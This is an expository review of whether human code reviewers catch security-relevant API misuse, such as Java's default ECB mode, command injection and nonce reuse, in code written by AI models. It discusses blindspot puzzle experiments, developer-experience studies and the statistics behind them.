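# Do expert human reviewers catch security-relevant API misuse in code written by AI models?

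## API misuse, blindspots and what a reviewer is asked to do

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a library or programming language offers to the programs that use it. Programmers who need to encrypt a file or open a secure connection usually call an existing function, which works correctly only if the call meets certain conditions on its inputs and context. API misuse is a call that breaks those conditions. Some misuse only makes a program slow or unreliable, but security researchers use the term more narrowly, for misuse that can weaken a program's protection against attack.

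Misuse of security APIs is common. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs*, reviewed 69 papers on the subject. They cite one study that found at least one misuse of a cryptographic API in nearly 95% of ten thousand Android apps, and another that found misuse in 72% of over two thousand open-source Java projects. Estimates vary with the sample, the year and the detection method, and those for cryptography on Android range from 25% to 100%. The causes include complicated interfaces, thin documentation and bad advice. Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2017), in *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, read 497 threads on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and found accepted answers that recommended trusting every certificate a server presents, which disables the check that a secure connection depends on.

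AI models that write code (coding models), either alone or as agents that edit files and submit the result, now produce much of the code that people review. There is some reason to doubt that expert reviewers catch API misuse in this code. *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) and *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2023) report controlled experiments in which experienced developers understood risky calls no better than novices did.

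### Why an insecure call can pass its tests

A test usually gives a program some input and checks that the output is correct. Security depends on what happens when an attacker supplies the input or watches the output, which ordinary tests seldom try. *Don't forget your classics* (Patnaik, Dwyer and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1975 passage in which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that errors that open unwanted access paths "will not be noticed during normal use". Mousavi and colleagues describe an app that opens an encrypted connection but accepts any hostname. The tests pass because the app reaches the right server and the data arrives, but an attacker who impersonates the server can read the user's personal information.

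A textbook example takes three lines of Java:

```java
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
byte[] ciphertext = cipher.doFinal(plaintext);
```

AES is a widely used standard cipher that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks under a secret key. Anything longer than one block needs a *mode of operation*, a rule for handling the sequence of blocks. The string passed to `getInstance` can name the algorithm, the mode and the padding (the filler that completes the last block), but Java also accepts the algorithm alone. If the mode is left out, two of Java's built-in providers, the components that do the encrypting, default to ECB (Electronic Codebook) mode for many block ciphers, according to Oracle's *JDK Providers Documentation*.

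ECB encrypts each block separately. If *P*ᵢ is the *i*-th block of the original data and *E*ₖ is encryption under key *k*, the encrypted block is

*C*ᵢ = *E*ₖ(*P*ᵢ).

When ECB encrypts blocks under one key, two output blocks are equal exactly when their input blocks are equal (*C*ᵢ = *C*ⱼ exactly when *P*ᵢ = *P*ⱼ). Suppose a clinic encrypts its records with ECB and one block of each record holds only the diagnosis. A thief who steals the database cannot decrypt it, but can group the patients by diagnosis. If one patient's diagnosis is public, the thief then knows the diagnosis of everyone in that group. Other modes prevent this by mixing in a fresh value. In CBC mode, *C*ᵢ = *E*ₖ(*P*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁), where ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit and the chain starts from an unpredictable block, the initialisation vector. Equal input blocks then almost never produce equal output blocks. NIST, the US standards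 institute, wrote in its *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* (2022) that its national vulnerability database treats ECB encryption of confidential information as a severe vulnerability.

The natural test for these three lines is to encrypt a message, decrypt it and check that the result matches the original. ECB passes that test for every message, as any correct mode does. Its output also looks random, at least for short and varied data.

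To see the problem, a reviewer has to know that AES needs a mode, that Java defaults to ECB when the programmer does not choose one, and that ECB leaks patterns. They must then judge whether the data is confidential and longer than a block. The code shows only the name of a respected cipher, and the compiler does not check the string for a missing mode. An attentive specialist might notice that there is no initialisation vector, but only if they expected one.

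The call's own documentation doesn't supply this knowledge either. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java's open-source version, mentions "provider-specific default values" where its reference text for the Cipher class explains the short form. It put the recommendation to spell out all the parts in a separate guide to providers, and in OpenJDK's *Add note to Cipher javadoc about using full transformation* a developer asked for similar wording on the Cipher page. Java 26 added a setting that can disable chosen cryptographic algorithms, but OpenJDK ships it with none disabled. Static analysers, however, which search code for known flaw patterns without running it, can find this call easily. MobSF, a mobile security project, has a rule that matches the first line of the example exactly.

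### Blindspots

Oliveira and colleagues define a blindspot as a developer's misconception, misunderstanding or oversight when using an API function, which leads them to break the recommended way of using it and possibly to introduce a vulnerability. Misuse is the resulting error in the code. Their example is `strcpy`, a C function that copies text from one place in memory to another without checking that it fits. Programmers have known for decades that it can overwrite neighbouring memory. Yet a developer who missed the danger in an earlier study said people assume the function is fine because it belongs to the standard library: "It's not called unsafe_strcpy() or anything".

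An ordinary bug makes a program do the wrong thing in normal use, and somebody eventually notices. Oliveira and colleagues wanted to exclude such bugs, so they avoided bug databases when choosing their examples, and they describe their code as bug-free and functionally correct. Two of their cryptographic cases do not quite fit that description. One omits a final step, which cuts off the end of the encrypted data, and another leaves a stream unclosed and produces data that nobody can decrypt. An encrypt-and-decrypt test would expose both. The AES example fits better because normal use never reveals its flaw.

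A blindspot also differs from general ignorance of security. Oliveira and colleagues recall from earlier work that developers did adopt a security mindset once a researcher raised the topic. Without that prompt, they tend to trust an API and behave as if they had outsourced security to the people who wrote it. This suggests a failure of attention, which a reminder might fix. The AES default fits that explanation less well, because a developer can think hard about security, choose a strong cipher as a result, and still not know what Java does when no mode is specified. The definition of a blindspot covers both inattention and missing knowledge, but it makes a large practical difference which of them is the main problem for reviewers.

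### What happens in a code review

In code review, reviewers read a proposed code change before it enters the shared code, and either approve it or ask for corrections. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. An author submits the change as a pull request. The author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the altered lines and comment on them. The author responds and revises, and the exchange continues until the reviewers accept the change or someone closes the pull request. Teams use review to find defects, but also to improve the code, spread knowledge and share ownership, so a reviewer who approves a change has not necessarily looked for security flaws.

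Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 about what happens when AI writes the code. Among the 322 who answered questions on how their reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that it had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees gave two reasons. AI tools fix small problems before a person sees the code, which frees the reviewer for larger ones. Pull requests have also become larger and more numerous, and some authors submit code without taking proper care over it, so reviewers have less time for each line. A missing cipher mode is a very low-level concern, so the shift does no harm if the tools remove such flaws before review, but otherwise reviewers are giving less attention to the details where these flaws occur.

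Reviewers of AI-written code also lose information about the author. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matched questions about changes they perceived as mainly human-written and mainly AI-written. For AI-written changes, respondents relied less on the author's track record and familiarity with that part of the system, and more on the expertise of the person who had prompted the model. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of respondents when the change was AI-written, compared with 14.6% when it was human-written. A reviewer can learn something by asking a colleague why the mode is missing from their code, but a person who submits a model's code may never have considered the matter.

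Most respondents (61.1%) also said they require more evidence before they approve AI-written changes. This is in slight tension with the hurried reviewing that Newman's interviewees describe, though the same person can demand more evidence and still have too little time to examine it. Both studies rely on developers' self-reports, and neither measured whether developers spot flaws.

### Detection rates and false alarms

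The obvious measure of a reviewer is the detection rate, the share of flawed changes in which the reviewer reports the flaw. A comment about something else in the same change, such as a variable name three lines above a misused AES call, does not count as a detection.

A detection rate can be badly misleading on its own. A reviewer who writes "possible security problem" on every change detects 100% of the flaws but is useless. A study therefore also needs to count false alarms, reports of a flaw where there is none, and it can do so fairly only if it includes some clean code. Even a modest false alarm rate is a problem when flaws are rare. If 20 of 1,000 changes contain a security-relevant misuse, a reviewer who detects 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of the clean changes makes 16 correct reports and 98 false ones. Only about one warning in seven is correct, and authors may soon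 stop reading them carefully. With false alarms on 1% of clean changes, the same detection rate gives 16 correct reports and about 10 false ones. Counting false alarms also matters when researchers tell reviewers to look for vulnerabilities, because the detection rate rises whether the instruction sharpens their judgement or just makes them report more of everything.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a flaw. Mousavi and colleagues describe a study of Android apps that used a Google service for detecting tampered devices. The study first reported misuse in all of them, but when the researchers attempted attacks, they could exploit only a small set. ECB has some legitimate uses. Oracle notes that it works well for single blocks, and NIST has decided to limit its approval to cases that other standards specifically allow, such as one challenge-response protocol. A reviewer who objects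 to ECB in these cases raises a false alarm, despite recognising the pattern correctly.

### Who counts as an expert

"Expert" can mean at least three things in this literature, and a person can easily be an expert in one sense but not the others. One meaning is general experience, which covers years of programming, seniority and skill in a language. Oliveira and colleagues measured something close to this: years of programming, skill in Java, and a technical score based on developers' ratings of their own knowledge of 17 topics. The topics included cryptography, but also file compression and networking, and a high total does not show that a person has ever looked for a vulnerability.

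Security expertise is training or regular practice in finding vulnerabilities. Knowledge of a particular API is narrower still. In the AES case, it means knowing what Java does when the mode is missing. A programmer with twenty years of Java may never have encrypted anything. A security tester who works mainly on C programs may understand ECB well but not know that Java selects it by default. A junior developer who fixed this exact fault last month will see it at once. So if an experiment finds that experience makes no difference, that result applies only to the kind of experience it measured, and a company might still do better to send such changes to a security specialist.

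### From the experiments to the review of model-written code

Much of the evidence comes from settings unlike the review of a coding model's pull request. Applying a study's result to such a review requires up to three inferences, and the result is relevant only to the extent that those inferences hold.

Brun and colleagues conclude from their puzzle experiment that having one experienced developer review all production code is not enough protection. The puzzles give this conclusion some support, since participants read finished code and answered questions about its behaviour. Rahman, Lin and colleagues even call the puzzles a code review task in their poster on the Java experiment, *API Blindspot Why Experienced Developers Write Vulnerable Code*. But each puzzle comes with a question that points at what the code might do, and reviewers aren't given that question in a real review. Studies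 in which people write programs are less direct evidence about review. A developer who picks the wrong call may still recognise it as wrong in someone else's code, or may approve it because they would have written the same.

Results from short exercises also may not carry over to real code changes. The Java puzzles fitted on one screen, and the researchers had removed whatever a reader did not need. Real pull requests can spread across many files and arrive in the middle of other work, which should make flaws harder to find. But working reviewers can look things up and consult colleagues, and an analyser may already have flagged the call. It is hard to say in advance whether they would find more or fewer flaws than reviewers did in the puzzles.

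The last step is to apply findings about human-written code to model-written code. The AES call is equally insecure whoever wrote it, and a reviewer who does not know Java's default will miss it either way, so findings about missing knowledge should carry over fairly well. Findings about attention and trust are less safe to apply, because reviewers may be more or less suspicious of a model's code than of a colleague's. Models may also make different mistakes from people, and the mix changes as models improve. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024) found that ChatGPT sometimes imported security libraries that do not exist, an error the compiler catches before a reviewer has to.

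## Puzzle experiments on whether experience helps developers understand risky API calls

Two experiments by overlapping teams supply most of the evidence that experience does not protect developers from blindspots. Oliveira and colleagues tested 109 Java developers between December 2016 and November 2017. Brun and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Python with 129 other developers and new puzzles. A separate team, Ivory, Towse and colleagues, later gave some of the Python puzzles to 37 freelance programmers in *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (2026).

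The results show fairly clearly that developers often misjudge what a risky call can do. They are much less clear about experience.

### Participants and puzzles

Oliveira's team advertised through universities, social media, programming forums and personal contacts, mainly in the United States, Brazil, India, Bangladesh and Malaysia. Of the 168 people who wrote to them, 109 produced usable data: 70 professionals and 39 senior undergraduate or graduate students. The Python experiment began with 423 enquiries and ended with 91 professionals and 38 students. Brun's team counted anyone with more than a year of professional experience as a professional, so participants in that group could be fairly junior.

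Both teams told participants that the study was about how developers interpret and reason about code, and did not mention security before the puzzles. Each participant worked on six puzzles, four with a blindspot and two controls without one. Each puzzle had a short scenario, up to a screen of code, an open question about what the code does, and a multiple-choice question. The accuracy figures come only from the multiple-choice answers.

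One Java puzzle begins by asking the participant to review a method from a web application. The method, `setDate`, takes a date as text, tries to change the server's date, and returns true if that worked. In condensed form:

```java
static boolean setDate(String date) throws Exception {
    String command = "CMD /C DATE " + date;
    Process process = Runtime.getRuntime().exec(command);
    return process.waitFor() == 0;
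}
```

The method appends the caller's text to the word DATE and passes the result to the Windows command shell. The shell accepts several commands on one line, so a caller can supply a valid date followed by a second command, and the server will run both. In Oliveira and colleagues' example, the second command shuts down the server. The method works correctly for every ordinary date. A safe version would check the text first, or accept a Java `Date` object instead of free text.

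Participants then had to pick the one true statement about calling `setDate` with an arbitrary string. The correct answer was that the method might do more than change the date. The other options were that a wrongly formatted date causes an exception, that the method cannot change the date, that the code misinterprets the result of `waitFor`, and that the web application crashes.

Participants have to recognise the danger among five options rather than think of it unaided. One Python puzzle, printed in a 2021 preprint of the Python study by Brun and colleagues, helps them further by giving them a system command to consider. Its program asks the user for a file path with Python 2's `input` function, which runs whatever the user types as code, and participants must choose what happens if the user types that command. The Python participants were free to use outside resources, so anyone who looked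 up `input` could have worked out the answer.

Six of the eight controls in the Java experiment use a function that also appears in a blindspot puzzle, but use it safely, so a participant could not score well just by distrusting certain function names. However, the blindspot questions concern security indirectly, while the control questions concern ordinary behaviour, and this may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

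The controls could also have measured false alarms. In a Python control about a music database, the question is what information a user could retrieve, and one wrong option is "Any attribute from the database". A participant who wrongly suspected an attack might choose it. But both teams scored answers only as right or wrong, so their accuracy figures do not separate false suspicion from other mistakes. As printed in the preprint, this control also calls `input`, which is harmless in Python 3 but not in Python 2, so a reader who assumed the older version had some reason to be suspicious.

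### How often developers were right

Blindspots lowered accuracy in both languages:

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 109 | 129 |
| Correct answers without a blindspot | 46% | 74% |
| Correct answers with a blindspot | 29% | 36% |
| Odds ratio for the presence of a blindspot | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An odds ratio of 0.44 means that a blindspot cut those odds to 44% of their value on the controls. The 95% confidence interval in Java, roughly the range of values consistent with the data, is 0.31 to 0.63. The whole range is well below 1, which would mean no difference.

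Brun and colleagues describe the effect as more pronounced in Python. The gap between control and blindspot puzzles was wider there because the Python developers did far better than the Java developers on the controls and only slightly better on the blindspot puzzles. The Java developers got more than half of the controls wrong, which suggests that many of them found the Java puzzles hard for reasons unrelated to security.

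The 29% also looks worse once guessing is taken into account. The puzzles that the researchers print in full have five options each, so a participant who picks at random is right 20% of the time. Suppose a share *k* of participants know the answer and the rest pick at random. Accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, which gives *k* = (5*a* − 1)/4.

*k* is about 11% for the Java blindspot puzzles and 20% for the Python ones. For the control puzzles, it is about a third in Java and two thirds in Python.

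These estimates are probably too pessimistic because they assume that people who miss a blindspot choose at random. Ivory and colleagues note that the puzzles include a wrong answer that appeals to anyone who misses the flaw. If most such people choose it, few are right by luck, and the share who understood the Java calls is closer to 29%. On either assumption, most developers did not understand most of the risky calls, even though the correct answer was among the choices.

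How well this generalises to other calls is less clear. The main statistical models account for differences in ability between participants, but not for differences in difficulty between puzzles. Each experiment had 16 blindspot puzzles, but the Java experiment had only eight controls and the Python one only six, so a few unusually easy controls could widen the gap. The confidence intervals do not fully reflect this possibility. The same pattern appeared in both languages with different puzzles, which is somewhat reassuring.

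The 2026 follow-up adds less on this point because it reused eight puzzles, only two of them controls. It does show that the result holds for new people in a somewhat more realistic setting. Ivory and colleagues recruited on the freelancing site Upwork in late 2023, advertising for a "Code Review", and checked applicants' job histories and public code. The blindspots again lowered the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 0.28).

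### Complexity and confidence

Both teams also looked at cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Code with no branches or loops has a complexity of 1, and each branch or loop adds to it. In Java, the gap between blindspot puzzles and controls was largest for the most complex code, while in Python it was largest for the simplest code and disappeared for the most complex.

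Brun and colleagues suggest that Python developers may be careless with code that looks simple. Participants' ratings offer some support, since they rated the Java puzzles as more difficult overall. In their abstract, Brun and colleagues instead say that Python developers notice less in complex code, which does not fit their results. The result may instead depend on a handful of puzzles. Only three of the 22 Python puzzles counted as highly complex. In Java, part of the widening gap came from the controls, which developers solved more often as complexity rose. The published article and the preprint also differ on whether 12 or 8 Python puzzles were simple, although they report identical test statistics. These findings are a poor basis for predicting which pull requests reviewers will misread.

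The evidence on how participants perceived the puzzles is stronger. After each puzzle, participants rated its difficulty and clarity, their familiarity with the functions, and their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10. In the Java experiment, average confidence was 0.11 points lower on blindspot puzzles than on controls, with an interval from 0.36 points lower to 0.15 points higher, so any real difference is probably less than half a point. The differences in difficulty, clarity and familiarity were similarly small, and there were no reliable differences in the Python experiment either.

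A reviewer who slows down only when code seems difficult or unfamiliar would have had no particular reason to slow down here.

Brun and colleagues also conclude that perceived difficulty, clarity and familiarity did not affect whether developers solved the puzzles. But the models they describe compare ratings between the two kinds of puzzle, which doesn't test that conclusion. Ivory and colleagues tested whether a developer's confidence predicted a correct answer. In one of their models, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.23, but they found no significant effect in another model that also included difficulty, effort and familiarity.

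### Whether experience made a difference

None of the Java team's three measures of experience significantly predicted how many of the four blindspot puzzles a developer solved. Oliveira and colleagues report these odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Blindspot puzzles | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Years of programming | 0.81 (0.15 to 4.45) | 3.47 (0.71 to 17.06) |
| Technical score | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.19) | 1.08 (0.87 to 1.34) |
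| Java skill | 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) | 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24) |

A ratio above 1 means that more experienced developers did better. The estimate for years of programming is slightly below 1, but the interval is so wide that the data are compatible with experience cutting the odds of a correct answer by 85% or more than quadrupling them. The table does not state how many years one step of this measure covers. The analysis did not find an effect, but with an interval this wide it provides little evidence about whether one exists.

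The intervals for the other two measures are narrower, but odds ratios multiply with each point on a scale. If the ratio for Java skill is per point on a rating scale, its upper limit of 1.45 would roughly triple the odds over three points.

The controls give another reason for doubt. None of the three measures significantly predicted success on them either, although I would expect experienced programmers to be better at working out what ordinary code does. Either experience doesn't help even with ordinary code, or the experiment was too insensitive to detect the benefit. The second seems more likely to me, given that the estimate for years of programming on the controls is 3.47.

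The comparison might have missed a real effect of experience for several reasons. The range of experience was narrow, with professionals having programmed for 6.3 years on average and students for 5.8. The measures also relied on self-report, and differences in how generously people rate themselves tend to hide real relationships. Finally, four puzzles are a very short test. A developer with a 29% chance of solving each puzzle would, by luck alone, solve none about a quarter of the time and two or more about a third of the time.

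The Java experiment did find one predictor, however. Developers who scored higher on openness, a personality trait related to curiosity and imagination, solved more blindspot puzzles, so the experiment could detect some differences between people. But openness made no difference in the Python experiment, where the only predictor was long-term memory, and the Java result may have been due to chance.

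### What the Bayes factors add

Brun and colleagues recognised that a non-significant result is ambiguous. Zoltan Dienes makes the general point in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (2014): such a result may count against a theory, or the data may simply be too weak to test it. One way to tell these apart is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

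*B* = P(data | experience has an effect) / P(data | experience has no effect).

A value near 1 means that the data are about equally probable under both hypotheses. Brun's team treated values between 0.33 and 1 as inconclusive and values below 0.33 as support for no effect. All the values for the Python measures of experience were below 0.0001. Taken at face value, the data were more than ten thousand times as probable if experience had no effect as if it had one.

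This is a real advance on the Java result, but the Bayes factor is less decisive than it looks because it depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed experience would have. If they assumed a large effect and the data show a small one, the Bayes factor will favour no effect, even if the small effect is real. Brun and colleagues do not state what they assumed, and for these measures they report Bayes factors and significance tests without odds ratios or intervals. Their result is good evidence against a large benefit from experience within the range they sampled, but it does not rule out a modest one.

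The follow-up shows how much the assumption can matter. Ivory and colleagues also found no significant effect of programming experience, and report a Bayes factor of 0.09. That figure matches a common approximation. For *k* measures, *n* participants and a test statistic *F*, it is

*B* ≈ (1 + *kF*/(*n* − *k* − 1))^(*n*/2) / *n*^(*k*/2).

Here *k* = 3, *F* = 1.83 and *n* = 34, the number of participants implied by the test's reported degrees of freedom. The top of the fraction, about 17, reflects how much the experience measures improve the prediction of scores. The bottom, about 198, is a penalty that depends only on the number of participants and measures. The three measures together accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores in this sample, compared with about 9% expected from chance alone. This is weak evidence in either direction, but the formula makes it look like support for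 no effect because it implicitly assumes that a real effect would be large.

The same team's power analysis points to the same weakness. They estimated that a study would need about 144 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the small benefit of Python experience that their data suggested, and they had 37. The estimate is rough because they simulated participants by adding random noise to the real participants' data.

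### The missing security specialists

Neither of the two main experiments recruited a group of security specialists, so their null results concern general experience.

Ivory and colleagues came a little closer to testing security expertise. They asked the freelancers how much they had learned about cybersecurity, formally or on their own, and how often they had to use it. The answers did not predict success on the puzzles, and the Bayes factor was below 0.01. But the answers were again self-reported, and they came from a small sample of general programmers. The team's simulation suggested that a study would need roughly 1,500 people to detect an effect as small as the one in their data. That effect was slightly negative, so the results give no hint that security knowledge helped. The study also did not test people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

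Over 78% of the freelancers gave perfect answers on a short reasoning test that most people find difficult, and the researchers suspect that some used ChatGPT. If those freelancers also used it on the code puzzles, any relationship between a person's own knowledge and their score would be harder to detect.

### Cryptographic puzzles

When Oliveira and colleagues separated the Java puzzles by type, blindspots reduced accuracy only for input and output functions, such as those that handle files. On cryptographic puzzles, developers did about as well with a blindspot as without one, which seems encouraging for catching cryptographic API misuse.

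However, there were only two cryptographic controls, and at most about half of the participants can have seen either one. Developers also found these two hard, with odds of a correct answer about a third of those on the input and output controls. When most people get a control wrong, accuracy on it can easily match accuracy on a blindspot puzzle, so two different controls might have produced a different result. The researchers call the comparison exploratory.

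The puzzles also tested an unusual kind of cryptographic error. All four cryptographic blindspots are mistakes in operating the encryption functions that lead to truncated or invalid encrypted output. Two are the omitted final step and the unclosed stream mentioned earlier. Of the other two puzzles, one uses the wrong form of the final step and one does not check how much space the output needs. None involves a weak algorithm or an insecure default like the one in the AES example. A developer can notice a missing step by reading the code carefully, but not a default.

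In Python, blindspots lowered accuracy for all three types of function, though less for cryptography than for the others. Together, the two experiments give no good reason to think reviewers are safe from blindspots in cryptographic code. Studies of programmers who work with cryptographic libraries are a better guide to whether experience helps with such code.

### Is one experienced reviewer enough?

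Brun and colleagues conclude that one experienced reviewer is not enough protection. Developers with several years of practice misunderstood most of the risky calls, which supports this conclusion even if the disputed finding about experience is wrong.

At the most favourable end of the Java interval, one step of experience multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.45. If a typical developer solves 29% of the blindspot puzzles, a colleague one step more experienced would solve about 65% and still miss more than a third. If real reviews resemble the puzzles at all closely, a company that relies on one such person will miss many of these flaws.

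The abstract of the Python study includes the stronger claim that long-term professionals make mistakes as often as relative novices. The data support this less well, because there were few real novices to compare the professionals with. Almost all of the participants had used Python for at least two years, and the professionals averaged 6.9 years of programming (table in the Brun and colleagues preprint). A team therefore can't conclude from these experiments that it makes no difference whether it picks a developer with one year of experience or one with twenty.

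Oliveira and colleagues also suggest that hiring an expert in security vulnerabilities may give false reassurance, because even highly experienced developers struggled. This does not follow, since they did not test such experts. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with their recommendation that companies set up separate security teams, which makes sense only if specialists notice problems that other developers miss.

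Developers would probably also fail to understand a risky call in model-written code, as with the AES default. But the printed puzzles list no author, so they can't be used to tell whether reviewers would check code more carefully if they knew a model wrote it. The experiments also don't measure the effect of warning reviewers to look for security flaws, because the researchers deliberately avoided doing so.

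## Studies of programmers using cryptographic APIs

The cryptographic puzzles tested omitted steps, but much of the misuse in real programs involves weak algorithms, fixed values or disabled checks. Researchers have studied these errors by scanning published code and by giving developers programming tasks. Most of these studies looked at people writing code rather than reviewing it, but they show what developers know about cryptography better than the puzzles do.

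### Experience in open-source Java projects

In *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues (2019) looked for developers who use Java's built-in cryptographic library well. They collected 2,324 open-source projects and ran CogniCrypt, a static analyser that checks each call against rules about its parameters, the order of calls and how classes fit together. They also looked up who last changed each line that used the library. CogniCrypt accepted 3,263 of the 9,160 lines, or about 36%.

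Hazhirpasand and colleagues measured a developer's experience in four ways: the number of lines of cryptographic API code the developer had written, the number of different cryptographic classes used, the number of projects, and the number of days on which the developer committed such code. They measured correctness as the share of a developer's lines that CogniCrypt accepted. They conclude that none of the four measures influenced correctness, although they report a direct test for only the first two.

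Those tests did find that developers with two to four lines differed significantly from those with five to eight and from those with nine or more, though the latter two groups did not differ from each other. At least half of the developers with two to four lines had none accepted. The researchers attribute this to arithmetic, since someone with two lines can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. They may be right, but the result would look much the same if beginners did worse at first, improved, and soon levelled off.

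Nine lines is also a low threshold for the most experienced group. The count excludes code written at work or in private projects, so a professional cryptographer with three public lines would be classed as a beginner.

This kind of correlation compares different people, so it can't show whether a person improves with practice. Experienced developers may take on harder jobs, which would hide any benefit of experience. Hazhirpasand and colleagues suggest that people who write more cryptographic code use more of the library and so have more chances to make mistakes. For five classes, including `Cipher`, the class in the AES example, CogniCrypt accepted at most 6.58% of uses, so any effect of experience would be hard to detect there. The study is good evidence that having written some cryptographic code does not make a developer reliable, but it is much weaker evidence about deep expertise.

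### Experience in programming experiments

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same job. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, recruited 256 Python developers through the code-hosting site GitHub and assigned each one of five cryptographic libraries. Participants had to generate and store a key, then encrypt and decrypt text. About two in five worked with public-key cryptography and also had to validate a certificate. The instructions described an app for people who collect sensitive information in dangerous places and whose devices might be confiscated and hacked, so participants had good reason to think about security.

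On tasks that used one shared key, the odds that a working solution was secure were about 19 times higher with cryptography.io, which can apply settings automatically, than with PyCrypto, which left them to the programmer.

Neither Python experience nor previous use of the assigned library improved the statistical model of security enough to stay in it. The researchers counted participants as experienced if they used Python at work or had used it for more than five years. These results are weak evidence of no effect, especially for the library, which only 18 participants had used before. A security background was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a secure solution, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 2.61. The paper's introduction says that people with such a background were more likely to write secure code, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

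*Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (Acar, Stransky and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment, in which 307 GitHub users worked on the same security-related programming tasks. The security of their code did differ with their self-reported years of experience, as did its functionality. The study found no significant difference between students and others, between professionals and others, or between people with and without a security background.

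This is the clearest result against the blindspot experiments. The study had more than twice as many participants as either of them, so it could have detected a modest benefit that they missed. According to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), the tasks included storing credentials and writing a URL shortener as well as encryption, so the relationship may partly reflect general programming skill.

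Other experiments found no such benefit. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development* cites a study of password storage by Naiakshina and colleagues in which years of Java experience had no significant effect on security. *Worrisome Patterns in Developers* (2021) describes an experiment with 54 developers as showing that experience is not decisive for secure code. General experience probably helps a little with some tasks, but not enough to rely on.

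### Why developers misuse these libraries

For *Jumping through hoops* (2016), Nadi, Krüger and colleagues read the top 100 Stack Overflow posts on Java cryptography. According to Acar and colleagues, they traced most of the problems to the complexity of the API rather than ignorance of the subject. Nadi and colleagues also surveyed 11 people who had asked such questions and 37 others who had used Java's cryptographic APIs. Hazhirpasand and colleagues report that these developers felt confident about choosing the right concept but had trouble using some of the algorithms correctly. The developers found the APIs too low-level and wanted functions built around whole tasks, such as encrypting a file.

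These answers are probably better at explaining why code fails to run than why it is insecure. Developers ask for help when they get an error, and Meng and colleagues found that uninformative error messages and unstated rules about how to call the functions were common obstacles. But an insecure call often produces no error, so developers may not know they have a problem to report. In 78 of 396 tasks in the Python library experiment, participants wrongly believed that their solution was secure.

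The sources developers copy from also affect how secure their code is. PyCrypto's documentation included an AES example in ECB mode and did not warn that ECB was the default. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) found in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* that warnings built into a library can help by giving developers better information at the right moment.

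### The main kinds of misuse

Each common kind of misuse requires the reader to know something different:

| Misuse | What appears in the code | What a reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm or mode | An old name such as DES or MD5, or no mode at all | Which algorithms are obsolete, and what the library chooses by default |
| Fixed key or initial value | A constant in place of a key, initialisation vector or salt | Which values must be secret and which must be fresh each time |
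| Predictable randomness | The clock, or an ordinary random number function | That attackers can guess these values, and that the library has a separate generator for secrets |
| Disabled certificate check | A function that accepts any certificate, or no hostname comparison | What a secure connection must verify, and which checks the library leaves to the caller |

A salt is a random value that a program mixes with a password before turning it into a key, so two people with the same password get different keys.

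Obsolete algorithms are the easiest to catch when the code names them, because a reviewer can look the name up. Fixed values can be much harder. Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, describe a program that sent encrypted messages between a cash machine and a bank. In condensed form, its sending function was:

```go
var nextNonce uint64 = 1337

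func sendMessage(message []byte) {
    box := seal(message, nextNonce, sharedKey)
    send(box, nextNonce)
    nextNonce++
}
```

A nonce is a value that must never repeat under the same key. The programmer evidently knew this, since the last line changes the nonce after every message. But the client reset the counter to 1337 for each new transaction, and the server also started from 1337, so the nonces repeated.

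Encryption of this type turns the key and nonce into a stream of bits *S* and combines it with the message: *C* = *P* ⊕ *S*. If two messages share a nonce, they share *S*, and it cancels out:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂.

An eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can then read the other. To see the flaw, a reviewer has to know that nonces must stay unique for as long as the key is in use. The reviewer also has to know how often the counter restarts, which this function does not show.

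Hazhirpasand and colleagues found that developers who used `SecureRandom`, Java's generator for secrets, almost always used it correctly. The figure leaves out developers who used Java's ordinary generator when they needed `SecureRandom`, so it may understate how often developers make mistakes with randomness.

Developers had the most trouble with certificate checks. In the Python library experiment, only 22.4% of the participants who had to write one produced working code, and none of that code was secure. Meng and colleagues found that developers were advised to trust every certificate as a way to get rid of verification errors. A reviewer who knows what the check is for should notice a function that accepts every certificate, but may miss the absence of a hostname comparison because no line of code shows the mistake.

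### Slips and misunderstandings

The sending function above came from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a series of contests that Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) describe in a paper of the same name. Teams had about two weeks to build a program with security requirements. Rival teams then received the source code and earned points for demonstrating flaws in it.

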